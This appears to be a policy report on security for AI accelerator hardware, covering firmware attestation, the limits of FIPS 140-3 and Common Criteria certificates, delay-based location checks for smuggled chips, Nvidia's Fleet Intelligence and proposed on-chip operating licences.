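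After installing version 1.8.0 or later of Nvidia's Hopper server firmware, users cannot return to version 1.7.1 or earlier, according to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. This restriction stops them from reinstalling versions with old flaws, but it may also stop them from returning to the last version that a reviewer examined.

Version numbers are a simpler but weaker check. After AMD fixed its microcode flaw, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed the minimum versions customers should find in their attestation reports: 4 for the security processor's boot loader, 24 for the SEV-SNP firmware and 219 for the microcode. A customer can infer from these numbers that AMD considers the flaw fixed, but they don't identify the code as precisely as a hash does, and no outside reviewer vouches for them.

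### The missing test

None of this published work shows how well a data-centre AI accelerator resists attack by its owner. Google's teams examined CPU firmware, the IBM and Ohio State team worked only from the host's software, and the TEE.fail team never touched a GPU's circuits. NCC Group reviewed Caliptra's design and firmware but did not attack a finished accelerator that contains it.

Makers may have run such tests privately, and a scope 3 review could include them, but the detailed results would normally stay confidential. In a useful public test, a skilled team would get several identical accelerators, some of which they could destroy. The test would measure how much time and money they needed to extract a key or run forbidden firmware on the first accelerator, and then on each additional one. CNAS has proposed a red-teaming programme for AI chips. Until someone publishes such results,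 governments have no measured figure for the time and money an owner would need to defeat the security of a thousand accelerators.

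## What security certificates cover

Most buyers look for a security certificate instead of testing a chip or reading a review of its firmware. Government agencies are often required to look for one.

Certification works in much the same way under every scheme. The maker specifies which part of its product it wants certified and chooses a published set of requirements. An accredited laboratory tests that part against those requirements. An issuing authority, usually a government body, then checks the laboratory's work and awards a certificate for particular hardware and firmware versions. Unlike a S.A.F.E. review, certification has a pass mark.

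The maker's choice of boundary greatly affects how useful the certificate is. Thales TCT's *FIPS 140 Certifications* gives the example of a server in which the certified module is only an encryption card inside the case. The rest of the server could have many vulnerabilities without affecting the certificate.

### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for *cryptographic modules*, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and stores keys. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data must use validated modules. According to Ezurio's *FIPS Cryptographic Modules*, FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from a 2012 international standard, which is about a decade older than the first GPU with a TEE.

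A module receives a level from 1 to 4 in each of several areas, and its overall level is the lowest of these. The levels differ most in physical security:

| Level | Physical protection required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | An opaque coating or case that shows signs of tampering |
| 3 | A hard coating or strong case; keys erased if someone opens a cover; protection or testing against abnormal temperatures and voltages |
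| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, with immediate erasure of keys; active protection against abnormal conditions and induced faults |

Apple labels one of its modules "SL2/PHY3" because it meets Level 3 for physical security but only Level 2 overall. At Level 2, the maker must document any side-channel defences the module has, but the module doesn't need to have any. IBM's cryptographic processors, which Petrie and Aarne count among the best-protected devices on sale, have reached Level 4.

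*Modules In Process*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how cryptographic modules are validated. The maker signs a contract with an accredited laboratory and hands over the module and its documents. The laboratory runs a prescribed set of tests and sends the results to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with Canada's Centre for Cyber Security. The programme's reviewers read the file and send back questions, which may lead to more tests. Once satisfied, they assign a certificate number and publish the validation. Because the reviewers rely on the laboratory's testing, they are unlikely to find a weakness that its tests miss.

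Much of the certification process is waiting. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs, a project that collects certification records, shows that a security module for Amazon's Nitro cards spent 377 days in the programme. It waited for 329 of those days, and the review and exchange of comments took the other 48.

The queue shrank from 279 modules on 10 February 2026 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 182 on 24 November (NIST, *Modules In Process List*). In *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, Archer (2026) credits the programme with a sustained effort to reduce the backlog. Archer's company, SafeLogic, submitted an encryption module on 19 May, and six months later the programme was still working through comments on it.

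### Common Criteria and the scoring of attacks

FIPS 140-3 covers only cryptography, while the *Common Criteria* are an international framework for evaluating almost any security product. The maker writes a *security target*, which describes the product, the threats it should resist and the conditions it assumes. An industry body or a group of buyers can also write a *protection profile*, a set of requirements for a type of product, so that competing products face the same test.

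An *evaluation assurance level*, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the design, the development process and the maker's own tests. It's easy to mistake this for a measure of strength. A separate component, the *vulnerability analysis*, comes closer to that, with levels from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The evaluators look for possible attacks and score how hard each would be. In the general method, the points include:

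| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 10 for three months, 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Access | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
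| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 7 if custom-made, 9 if several kinds are custom-made |

The easiest successful attack on a product must score at least 10 for the product to pass AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, 14 for AVA_VAN.3, 20 for AVA_VAN.4 and 25 for AVA_VAN.5.

The scores in this example, based on TEE.fail, are only illustrative. If an expert (6) needed three months (10) to develop the attack, using public information (0), specialised equipment (4) and their own server (0), the total would be 20, just enough for AVA_VAN.4. After publication, a proficient person (3) might repeat the attack within a week (1) with the same equipment (4). The total would then be 8, and the same processor would fail at every level.

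The access score matters a great deal if the attacker is the owner. An attack might take an expert (6) a month (4) with the machine and only standard equipment (0). If the machine is in a guarded building, the evaluators may rate access as difficult (10), and the total of 20 passes AVA_VAN.4. The building's owner has unlimited access, which adds no points, so the same attack scores 10 and passes only AVA_VAN.2.

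If a security target assumes that nobody hostile can touch the server, evaluators may never score an attack that uses a device on the memory bus, because it violates that assumption and so doesn't count as a failure of the product. Intel and AMD could therefore have a processor certified under their present threat models without fixing the weakness behind TEE.fail. A buyer should read the assumptions in a security target before looking at the certificate's level.

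### TPM certification and the EU scheme

The Trusted Computing Group certifies TPMs in two parts. The maker runs tests to show that the chip carries out the standard's commands correctly, and a laboratory evaluates the chip's security under the Common Criteria. The group's protection profile for PC TPMs requires EAL4, but raises the vulnerability analysis from the usual AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.4. It also requires the chip to resist physical tampering.

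The profile covers only the TPM itself, not the wires to the CPU or the boot software that supplies the measurements. An interposer like the TPM Genie can therefore feed false measurements to a certified TPM, which will sign them as the standard requires. This boundary is reasonable for a company that sells TPMs to many computer makers and has no control over their circuit boards, but someone still has to evaluate the rest of the computer.

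The *EUCC* scheme gives Common Criteria certification a single legal basis across the European Union. It has applied since February 2025, and certification is voluntary unless another law requires it. A certificate at the "substantial" level needs AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, and one at the "high" level needs AVA_VAN.3 or above. Certificates last up to five years, during which holders must watch for new vulnerabilities and the authorities can suspend or withdraw a certificate.

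EUCC has special rules for the most demanding evaluations of smart cards and similar devices, and of "hardware devices with security boxes". The second group includes payment terminals that erase their keys when opened. It might also include an accelerator in a flexHEG enclosure, but an ordinary H100 card has no such box.

### Certificates for accelerators

Nvidia's H100 has FIPS 140-3 certificate number 5446, at Level 2. Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia through the process, announced the result in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*.

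The H100 probably received its certificate about 29 months after it appeared on the list of modules in laboratory testing. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* dates its entry on that list to 22 February 2024. Two years later, it was still waiting for the programme's reviewers. *Cryptographic Testing*, from the testing laboratory atsec, dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026 and certificate 5461 to 5 August, which suggests that Nvidia received number 5446 between those dates. By then, Nvidia was already selling the next generation, Blackwell.

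Corsec calls the module the "H100 Tensor Core GPU" but doesn't give its boundary or firmware version. A buyer has to look these up in the *security policy*, the public document that accompanies a FIPS certificate. The first thing to check is whether the boundary includes the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* identifies the FSP as the hardware root of trust on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. If the module left it out, the certificate would cover some of the GPU's cryptography but not the part its attestation reports depend on.

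The certificate is not an evaluation of the H100's complete TEE. Even a boundary around the whole chip would leave out the CPU's TEE, Nvidia's driver and the services that check attestation reports. Inside the boundary, FIPS 140-3 has no test of whether a hostile host can read a customer's data through the GPU's control registers, a question Gu and colleagues investigated.

A newer Nvidia product entered the programme in August 2026. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026), reviewers began work on the "NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module" on 16 September, after 22 days in the queue, and were still reviewing it on 6 November. Vera is the CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, and PSC stands for Platform Security Controller, so the name probably refers to a security processor in the CPU rather than the Rubin GPU. NIST's list of 24 November did not name the module. It may have received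 a certificate, left the process or become one of the eight entries that NIST does not display.

Related certificates cover other parts of the machine or other products:

| Product | Scheme | Version | Outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD ASP Cryptographic CoProcessor ("Genoa"), part of the security processor in a server CPU | FIPS 140-3 | 0000000DFIPS2001 | The CPU's main cores and any attached GPU |
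| Nvidia DRIVE OS Virtualization Software, for cars | Common Criteria, EAL4+ | 6.0.9.3.1 | Data-centre GPUs and their firmware |
| Nuvoton NPCT7xx TPM 2.0 Cryptographic Engine, a discrete TPM | FIPS 140-3 | Hardware 0x00FC, firmware 7.2.5.1 | The bus, the CPU and the boot software |

The first row comes from a security policy by AMD (2025). The coprocessor performs cryptography for the chip, and an H100 in confidential mode may well rely on an AMD CPU of this kind. But SEV-SNP also depends on access checks and on the reverse map table, whose setup Schlüter and Shinde broke. Correct encryption in the coprocessor would not have prevented that attack.

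The DRIVE OS certificate runs from February 2026 to February 2031, according to sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (2026). It shows that Nvidia can get software that isolates virtual machines through a Common Criteria evaluation. Such an evaluation is closer to what a cloud customer needs than a test of encryption, but this one covers a different product.

NIST's lists show no other data-centre accelerator on its way to validation. The 24 November list has none among its 174 entries. NIST's *IUT List*, which covers modules still in laboratories, has 225 entries as of 28 November, and AMD's only one is Versal, a family of reprogrammable chips. This is fairly weak evidence of absence, because makers choose whether to be listed, a module's name may not reveal which chip contains it, and finished certificates are in a separate database. As of 28 November 2026, the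 public record described here contains one validated data-centre GPU and no evaluation of a complete accelerator TEE.

NIST (2025) lists the Nuvoton TPM as certificate 5057, posted on 15 September 2025, with a 120-page security policy (Nuvoton, 2025). A TPM does little besides store keys, compute hashes and sign reports, so a certificate for its cryptographic engine covers much of what its buyer relies on. A GPU, by contrast, spends nearly all its time on arithmetic. The H100 keeps model weights unencrypted while it works on them, and their safety depends on access checks that FIPS 140-3 mostly doesn't cover.

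### Certified encryption on an unsafe machine

Even if every encryption circuit in the developer's rented server were certified and free of mistakes, the server's owner could still steal the weights as in TEE.fail. The borrowed GPU report and the CPU report forged with a stolen key would both carry valid signatures.

The memory encryption that exposed the key also produced correct output. Intel's servers use AES-XTS, which NIST approves for protecting data on storage devices. A laboratory could run it on test data and find no errors in the output, but the encryption would still be deterministic, which is the weakness the attackers exploited.

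Advertising makes it harder to see what a certificate covers. wolfSSL's *NVIDIA Jetson GPU boards getting FIPS 140-3 OE certification* is about encryption software that runs on Nvidia's small Jetson Orin boards. "OE" stands for operational environment, the hardware and operating system on which a laboratory tested the software. The certificate will cover wolfSSL's code on that board, but not the board itself or its GPU.

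Corsec says FIPS validation provides "a high degree of product security". NIST is more careful, and notes on its certificate lists that its certification mark does not imply endorsement of the product by the US or Canadian government. The certificate is still useful to a buyer, because an independent laboratory has checked that the module uses approved algorithms, tests itself at start-up and handles keys according to the rules. Mistakes in any of these could expose a customer's data. But the certificate does not show that an H100 can resist tampering by its owner. Level 2 requires tampering to leave evidence, and an owner could tamper with the card in private, where nobody else would see that evidence.

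### When the firmware changes

A certificate applies only to the versions it names. If Nvidia fixes a flaw in certified firmware, the new version is uncertified until the laboratory and the programme have reviewed the change. FIPS has shorter routes for small changes and urgent fixes, and the Common Criteria have a similar procedure for changes with little effect on security. A larger change can require a new evaluation.

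The H100 may already have this problem. According to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, one release of its confidential computing software requires Hopper firmware version 1.8.0 or later on an H100. The laboratory began work on the GPU by early 2024. If the certificate names only an older version, customers must choose between certified firmware and that software release, and once they install 1.8.0 they cannot go back to the older version.

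The patched version is usually the safer choice, because a known flaw is a more definite danger than a missing certificate. Procurement rules may lead an agency to keep the certified version instead. They should at least allow a period in which the agency can install a security fix and keep using the product. EUCC partly addresses this problem by letting evaluators examine a maker's patching procedure in advance, so the maker can issue an urgent fix without restarting certification.

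A remote customer can compare the firmware version in an attestation report with the one on the certificate if both documents identify the firmware the same way.

### What a standard for AI chips would add

An evaluation for AI chips could reuse much of this framework. GlobalPlatform, an industry body, already has a Common Criteria protection profile for TEEs in phones and similar devices. A profile for accelerators would have to treat the owner as the attacker. The access score would then be zero in every calculation, and a maker could no longer pass by assuming that the chip sits in a guarded building.

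To cover a model's weights wherever they are stored or sent, the certified boundary would have to include the root of trust, the attestation key, the memory and the links between chips. The laboratory would also have to test the accelerator with each type of CPU it depends on. One necessary test, which a laboratory could not run by examining the GPU alone, is to present a genuine attestation report from one GPU while sending the data to another, and check whether the verifier detects the switch.

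The method for smart cards already separates the work of discovering an attack from the work of repeating it. Evaluators should separately score the work of repeating an attack on each additional accelerator card, and report whether a key taken from one card would let the attacker forge reports for the others. They would also need to recalculate the scores when researchers publish a new technique, since the score in the TEE.fail example fell from 20 to 8 without any change to the hardware.

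Physical protection is harder to carry over to accelerators. Most devices that reach FIPS Level 4 are small cryptographic processors that give off far less heat than a B200. Probably no accelerator available today could meet Level 4 as a whole. Requiring Level 4 for the component that holds the attestation key would be more realistic, but it would protect only the key, and someone who tapped the accelerator's memory or links could still read the weights.

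The other obstacle is time, because a 29-month process would not certify an accelerator until its successor was already on sale. Certifying shared components once would help. Smart-card makers do this by building on chips that already have a certificate. Caliptra, the open root of trust, is a natural candidate because several companies can use the same design in different chips. Thales, which sells key-storage devices, says that the identity Caliptra gives a chip could anchor PCIe link encryption validated at FIPS 140-3 Level 3. The laboratory would still have to check how each maker connected Caliptra to the rest of its chip, because Caliptra would be of little use if a debugging port bypassed it.

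## Location checks and operating licences on AI chips

A GPU's attestation report identifies the chip and its firmware but not its location, which is what a government enforcing export controls most wants to know. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. The protected hardware that signs attestation reports could help find smuggled chips. It could also enforce an *operating licence*, a permission that the owner must keep renewing to prevent the chip from stopping or slowing down.

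### Distance from delay

A location check by delay has three steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and replies.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.

Nothing travels faster than light, so if a message takes time *t* to go from a landmark server to the chip and back, the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is at most 8 × 300 / 2 = 1,200 kilometres away. Hong Kong is some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which lowers the limit to about 800 kilometres.

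| Round trip to Singapore | Limit at the speed of light in vacuum | Limit in fibre | Could the chip be in Hong Kong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | No |
| 8 ms | 1,200 km | 800 km | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only over a link faster than fibre |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Yes |

A cautious verifier should assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, because a smuggler could build a radio link, and radio signals travel through air at nearly that speed.

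Internet cables rarely run in a straight line, and routers add delay. The chip's signing time also delays the reply, and each millisecond of it adds 150 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance. A slow reply therefore does not show that the chip has moved. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby.

The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The random number stops the owner from sending an answer before the question arrives, and the signature stops a different machine from answering in the chip's place, protections that an ordinary network "ping" lacks.

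The landmark's maximum distance from the chip depends on which locations the verifier needs to rule out. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark in the city would need to receive a chip's reply in under a millisecond to show that the chip is not in China. GPS is more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls.

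### If the key leaves the chip

The delay shows where the key is, and the verifier assumes the key is still inside the chip. If a smuggler extracts the key, a cheap computer in Singapore can sign the replies while the GPU runs in China. Tee and Happel raise this objection to existing methods in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*.

TEE.fail extracted such keys from Intel's CPUs but not from a GPU. A single stolen key would also do less damage to location checks than it did to attestation, because a government looking for 10,000 particular GPUs expects 10,000 different signatures. A smuggler would have to extract the key from every missing chip, though the first success might make the rest easier.

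Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences in the hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A smuggler with thousands of GPUs could look for one that closely resembles the missing chip, so the method needs much larger tests before a government relies on it.

### Demonstrations and cost

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed delay checks for AI chips in 2024. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that a software-only version was feasible and relatively cheap. Transformer reports that a later demonstration on Nvidia H100s succeeded, using rented Google Cloud servers as landmarks. Nvidia privately demonstrated its own version in 2025, according to TRT World. Neither account gives accuracy figures or describes an attempt to cheat, so the demonstrations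 show that the mechanism runs on real GPUs but not how well it would work against a smuggler.

The cost looks modest. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, or at most $125 per GPU if the system covered 100,000 GPUs. Renting existing cloud servers would be cheaper, but the verifier would have to trust the cloud company about where its servers are.

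### The CSET comparison

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to the summary on CSET's *export controls* page, the two best ways to verify a chip's location are delay checks, which CSET calls ping-based verification, and physical inspections. A companion cost-benefit analysis found delay checks more cost-effective than inspections. CSET concludes that the most effective system would probably use delay checks supplemented by a few inspections.

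The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would accept sworn statements, according to the news site Infobae, though they are not one of CSET's two preferred methods. They cost very little, but they deter only a company that expects to still exist when someone discovers the lie. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country through a shell company or distributor, relabel them and ship them to China, after which the shell company disappears.

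CSET's combination of delay checks and inspections makes sense because each method covers a weakness of the other. A delay check can reach every connected chip every day, but it depends on the chip's key being secure. An inspector can look at only a few cards, but can confirm that a card that answered the delay check is in the rack.

Inspectors also help when chips do not respond to location checks, because they can ask to see the ones the owner says have failed. If 5% of a stock of 10,000 accelerators failed in a year, the owner would have an innocent explanation for 500 unresponsive chips. A smuggler who had sold 500 chips to China could offer the same explanation.

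IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests starting with delay checks, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour if something looks wrong. A video tour is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, particularly now that AI can generate convincing footage. IAPS adds that delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone switches them on. Transformer reports that most smuggling happens in transit, so a delay check would usually reveal a diversion only afterwards, when the chips fail to report from the expected site.

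A location check cannot show who is using a chip. A customer in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and that GPU will pass every delay test. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing to a working location system is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia designed for maintenance. Nvidia previewed it in December 2025 as an optional service for customers with many GPUs. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*, the company says the service contains no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

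The customer installs a small program, the *agent*, on each server. The agent records the GPUs' power use, temperature, workload, memory errors and connections, and sends the readings to Nvidia's free cloud service. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code and says the agent cannot change the server's settings.

Once a day, or on request, the agent also has Nvidia's remote service check each GPU's attestation report. This works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For Hopper GPUs such as the H100, the service receives the readings without the signed check, so it has to rely on software that the owner controls. This gap is a problem for export enforcement because vendors were openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen, according to a New York Times report that Transformer cites.

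An Nvidia official quoted by TRT World said the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also describes estimating location from delay, combined with server readings. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could identify which country a chip was in.

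Nvidia's technical article explains the attestation but not the location estimate, so it is unclear whether the GPU itself signs the timed reply. This matters because if the agent answers the timing test and the GPU signs a separate report once a day, the delay shows only where the agent is running. An owner could run the agent in Singapore and fetch the daily report from a GPU elsewhere, much as the TEE.fail team used a report from a GPU in another computer.

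On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the monitoring tool Fleet Intelligence. Martin reports that the tool was monitoring more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time, and that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came in the week that Nvidia's chief executive was due to answer questions from Congress about China's access to the company's chips.

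TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalty a provider would face. Nvidia might use a provider's status as an official partner to enforce it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from earlier that month, cites a report that cloud companies there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as partners. Some resellers may need little pressure. An executive at one with customers in Malaysia told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped those customers get approval for GPUs.

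The requirement should make it harder for an established neocloud to move GPUs unnoticed. It does much less to stop a shell company that poses as an ordinary buyer, because the rule covers only cloud providers and a smuggler will not install the agent. To find chips bought this way, Nvidia would have to compare its sales records with the GPUs that report and investigate the ones that don't.

### Licences that a chip must renew

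A location check can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but it cannot stop anyone from using it. A government cannot rely on a remote shutdown command either, because the owner can disconnect the chip from the internet and shield it from radio signals. An operating licence does not depend on such a command, because the chip runs only while it holds a recent permission. If the owner disconnects the chip, it cannot renew its permission and stops running when the current one expires.

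According to Infobae, US Congressman Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require operating licences for advanced processors. Engineers could build these licences in two quite different ways.

A firmware check is the quicker way. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes one that Petrie and his colleagues had proposed earlier, which uses the security hardware already in AI chips. Firmware in the chip's security processor would request a licence at start-up and at regular intervals, check its signature, and prevent the chip from running at full speed without a valid one. The maker could use updates to add the check to existing chips and later fix mistakes in it. But an owner who expects to lose permission has a strong reason to refuse the update, so the check would work best on chips that ship with it.

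Its main weakness is that a single check protects the whole chip, so an attacker who finds a bug in that firmware, or who gets past the signature check by glitching, can use all of it.

Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits, called *security blocks*, spread across the chip. Each one works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
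2. The block generates a 128-bit random number and sends it, usually through the owner, to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit and raises its allowance.
5. Every operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

That share is a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right. If any of these parts fails, the results are wrong. A thief would therefore have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them, which on the newest chips are too fine for most circuit-editing tools. Reading the chip under a microscope would not help, because the main design stores only a public key.

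The blocks take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Issuing the licences may be harder than fitting the blocks, because the signing key should be closely guarded but would have to be used very often. Petrie's calculations assume two licences per block per day. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would then need 20 billion signed licences a day, or about 230,000 a second, unless one signature could cover many blocks.

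Repeating a circuit 10,000 times also does not protect against a mistake in its design. A flaw in the random-number generator would be in every block, and nobody could patch it after manufacture. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on one chip. Some would use a counter instead of random numbers, some would use a shared secret key in case quantum computers break the public-key method, and some would use no cryptography.

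In the last of these, the block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal the 50 that the block asks for. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. That takes roughly 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second. An attacker who could keep requesting new challenges until an easy one came up would need much less time.

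| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Signed chip identity | On sale since the H100 | Protection of the key against the owner |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs | A published location method; signed checks on Hopper |
| Delay checks by independent landmarks | Prototype, demonstrated on H100s | Landmarks near the main data centres; tests against cheating |
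| GPU fingerprints | Prototype, in small-scale tests | Tests on thousands of similar GPUs |
| Licence checked in firmware | Proposed | New firmware and an organisation to issue licences |
| Licence checked by security blocks | Proposed; similar small circuits exist | New chips, plus the same kind of issuer |

### Shutting down the wrong chips

A faulty location check produces a false alarm that someone can investigate, while a faulty licence system shuts down a working data centre, which might be running a hospital's software or a company's entire business.

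The most ordinary cause would be a lost connection. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days, so that operators have time to restore the link or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. This protects a chip only while it keeps running, because every block's allowance returns to zero when the chip powers on. A data centre that lost both its electricity and its network in a storm could not restart its accelerators until new licences arrived. Storing the allowance through a power cut would solve this, but would give an attacker a stored value to tamper with.

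Blocks can also break. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, about 1% of chips would have at least one failure that year. In a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, that is about 100 chips a year, unless the designers include spare circuits.

If the licence issuer lost every copy of its signing key, all the chips that depend on that key would stop working permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. A thief with the key could license any of these chips, and nobody could replace the matching public key in chips already sold, because it is part of the circuit. Using a different key for each batch would limit the damage, but the manufacturer would have to change the circuit pattern between batches.

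Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence, which makes the key harder to steal or misuse. This requirement may also make licences easier to withhold. If five governments all had to sign, any one of them could shut down every chip by refusing. If only three of the five had to sign, it would take three refusals. Petrie's paper does not cover who the authorising parties should be.

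Slowing an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it would do less harm when the system makes a mistake. But smugglers could still use the slowed chips, since 10,000 running at a tenth of their normal speed can do as much work as 1,000 at full speed.

If a chip's licence were renewed only when the chip answered a landmark quickly enough, network delays would shut chips down. If one check in 100,000 failed because of a slow route, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs with daily checks would lose about one GPU a day, and each loss would interrupt a training run that used all of them. It would be safer to renew the licence after a slow answer and send an inspector.

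## Whether stronger hardware protection should be required

People who want governments to require stronger protection on AI chips have different aims. Some want to stop thieves from copying model weights. Others want to find smuggled chips, or to let rival countries check each other's promises about AI. One can accept the argument for any of these aims and reject the rest, and hardware that serves one aim may do little for another.

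### Keeping model weights from thieves

People who want to require hardware protection for model weights expect capable attackers, including states, to try to steal those of the best models. They also argue that these attackers can get past software defences, because operating systems, hypervisors and management tools contain more flaws than anyone can find. They conclude that weights should be decrypted only inside hardware that has first proved what code it is running.

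RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, May 2024) set out much of the case for stronger hardware protection. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and described five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It recommended confidential computing and called for new hardware that would hold a model's weights and release only answers to queries, much as a bank's key-storage device releases signatures but not the key. OpenAI's *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published the same month, called for trusted computing on accelerators. Weights would stay encrypted until they reached a GPU, and only GPUs with an approved identity could decrypt them.

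AI companies have since made partial progress. Apple and Google run sealed services that protect users' requests. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was protecting its newest model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. A month later, it published research on running models inside TEEs. None of the companies said in these announcements that it keeps every readable copy of a frontier model's weights in attested hardware.

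The premise about software defences is too sweeping, because the limit on outgoing data can slow theft without a new chip. If a data centre let out only 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need 16 days to remove the developer's 140 gigabytes of weights. Customers' answers would still fit within the limit, since 100 kilobytes is about 25,000 tokens of text. But the limit depends on network equipment that has its own flaws, and it does not stop a technician from carrying out a disk.

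The premise about theft is harder to check, because a company may not know that a state has copied its weights. Planning for theft still seems reasonable, given what the weights are worth. Attested hardware would keep the host's administrators from stealing the weights, but not the company's own researchers, who need to read and change the weights to do their jobs.

### Finding diverted chips

The export argument also rests on two premises, that smugglers divert a significant number of chips and that paperwork checks fail to catch them. The evidence for diversion is strong, but estimates of its size vary widely. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. Transformer cites a Financial Times finding of $1 billion worth of diverted chips in three months. In March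 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Nvidia disputes the scale of diversion, saying in October 2026 that what authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, Infobae reports. But documented cases are a poor guide to the total because they leave out whatever investigators missed. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has very few people to look for violations, according to Transformer.

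A shell company can pass paper checks with a genuine purchase order and address, then ship the chips elsewhere. A signed reply from the chip does not depend on the buyer's honesty in the same way, provided the signing key has stayed in the chip.

A better objection is that smuggling is only one route to advanced chips. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is almost twice the 450,000 that smugglers are estimated to have taken into China in 2024 and 2025. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped those shipments. Even a perfect location check would have made no difference to these sales, because the government had allowed them.

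### Checking agreements between rivals

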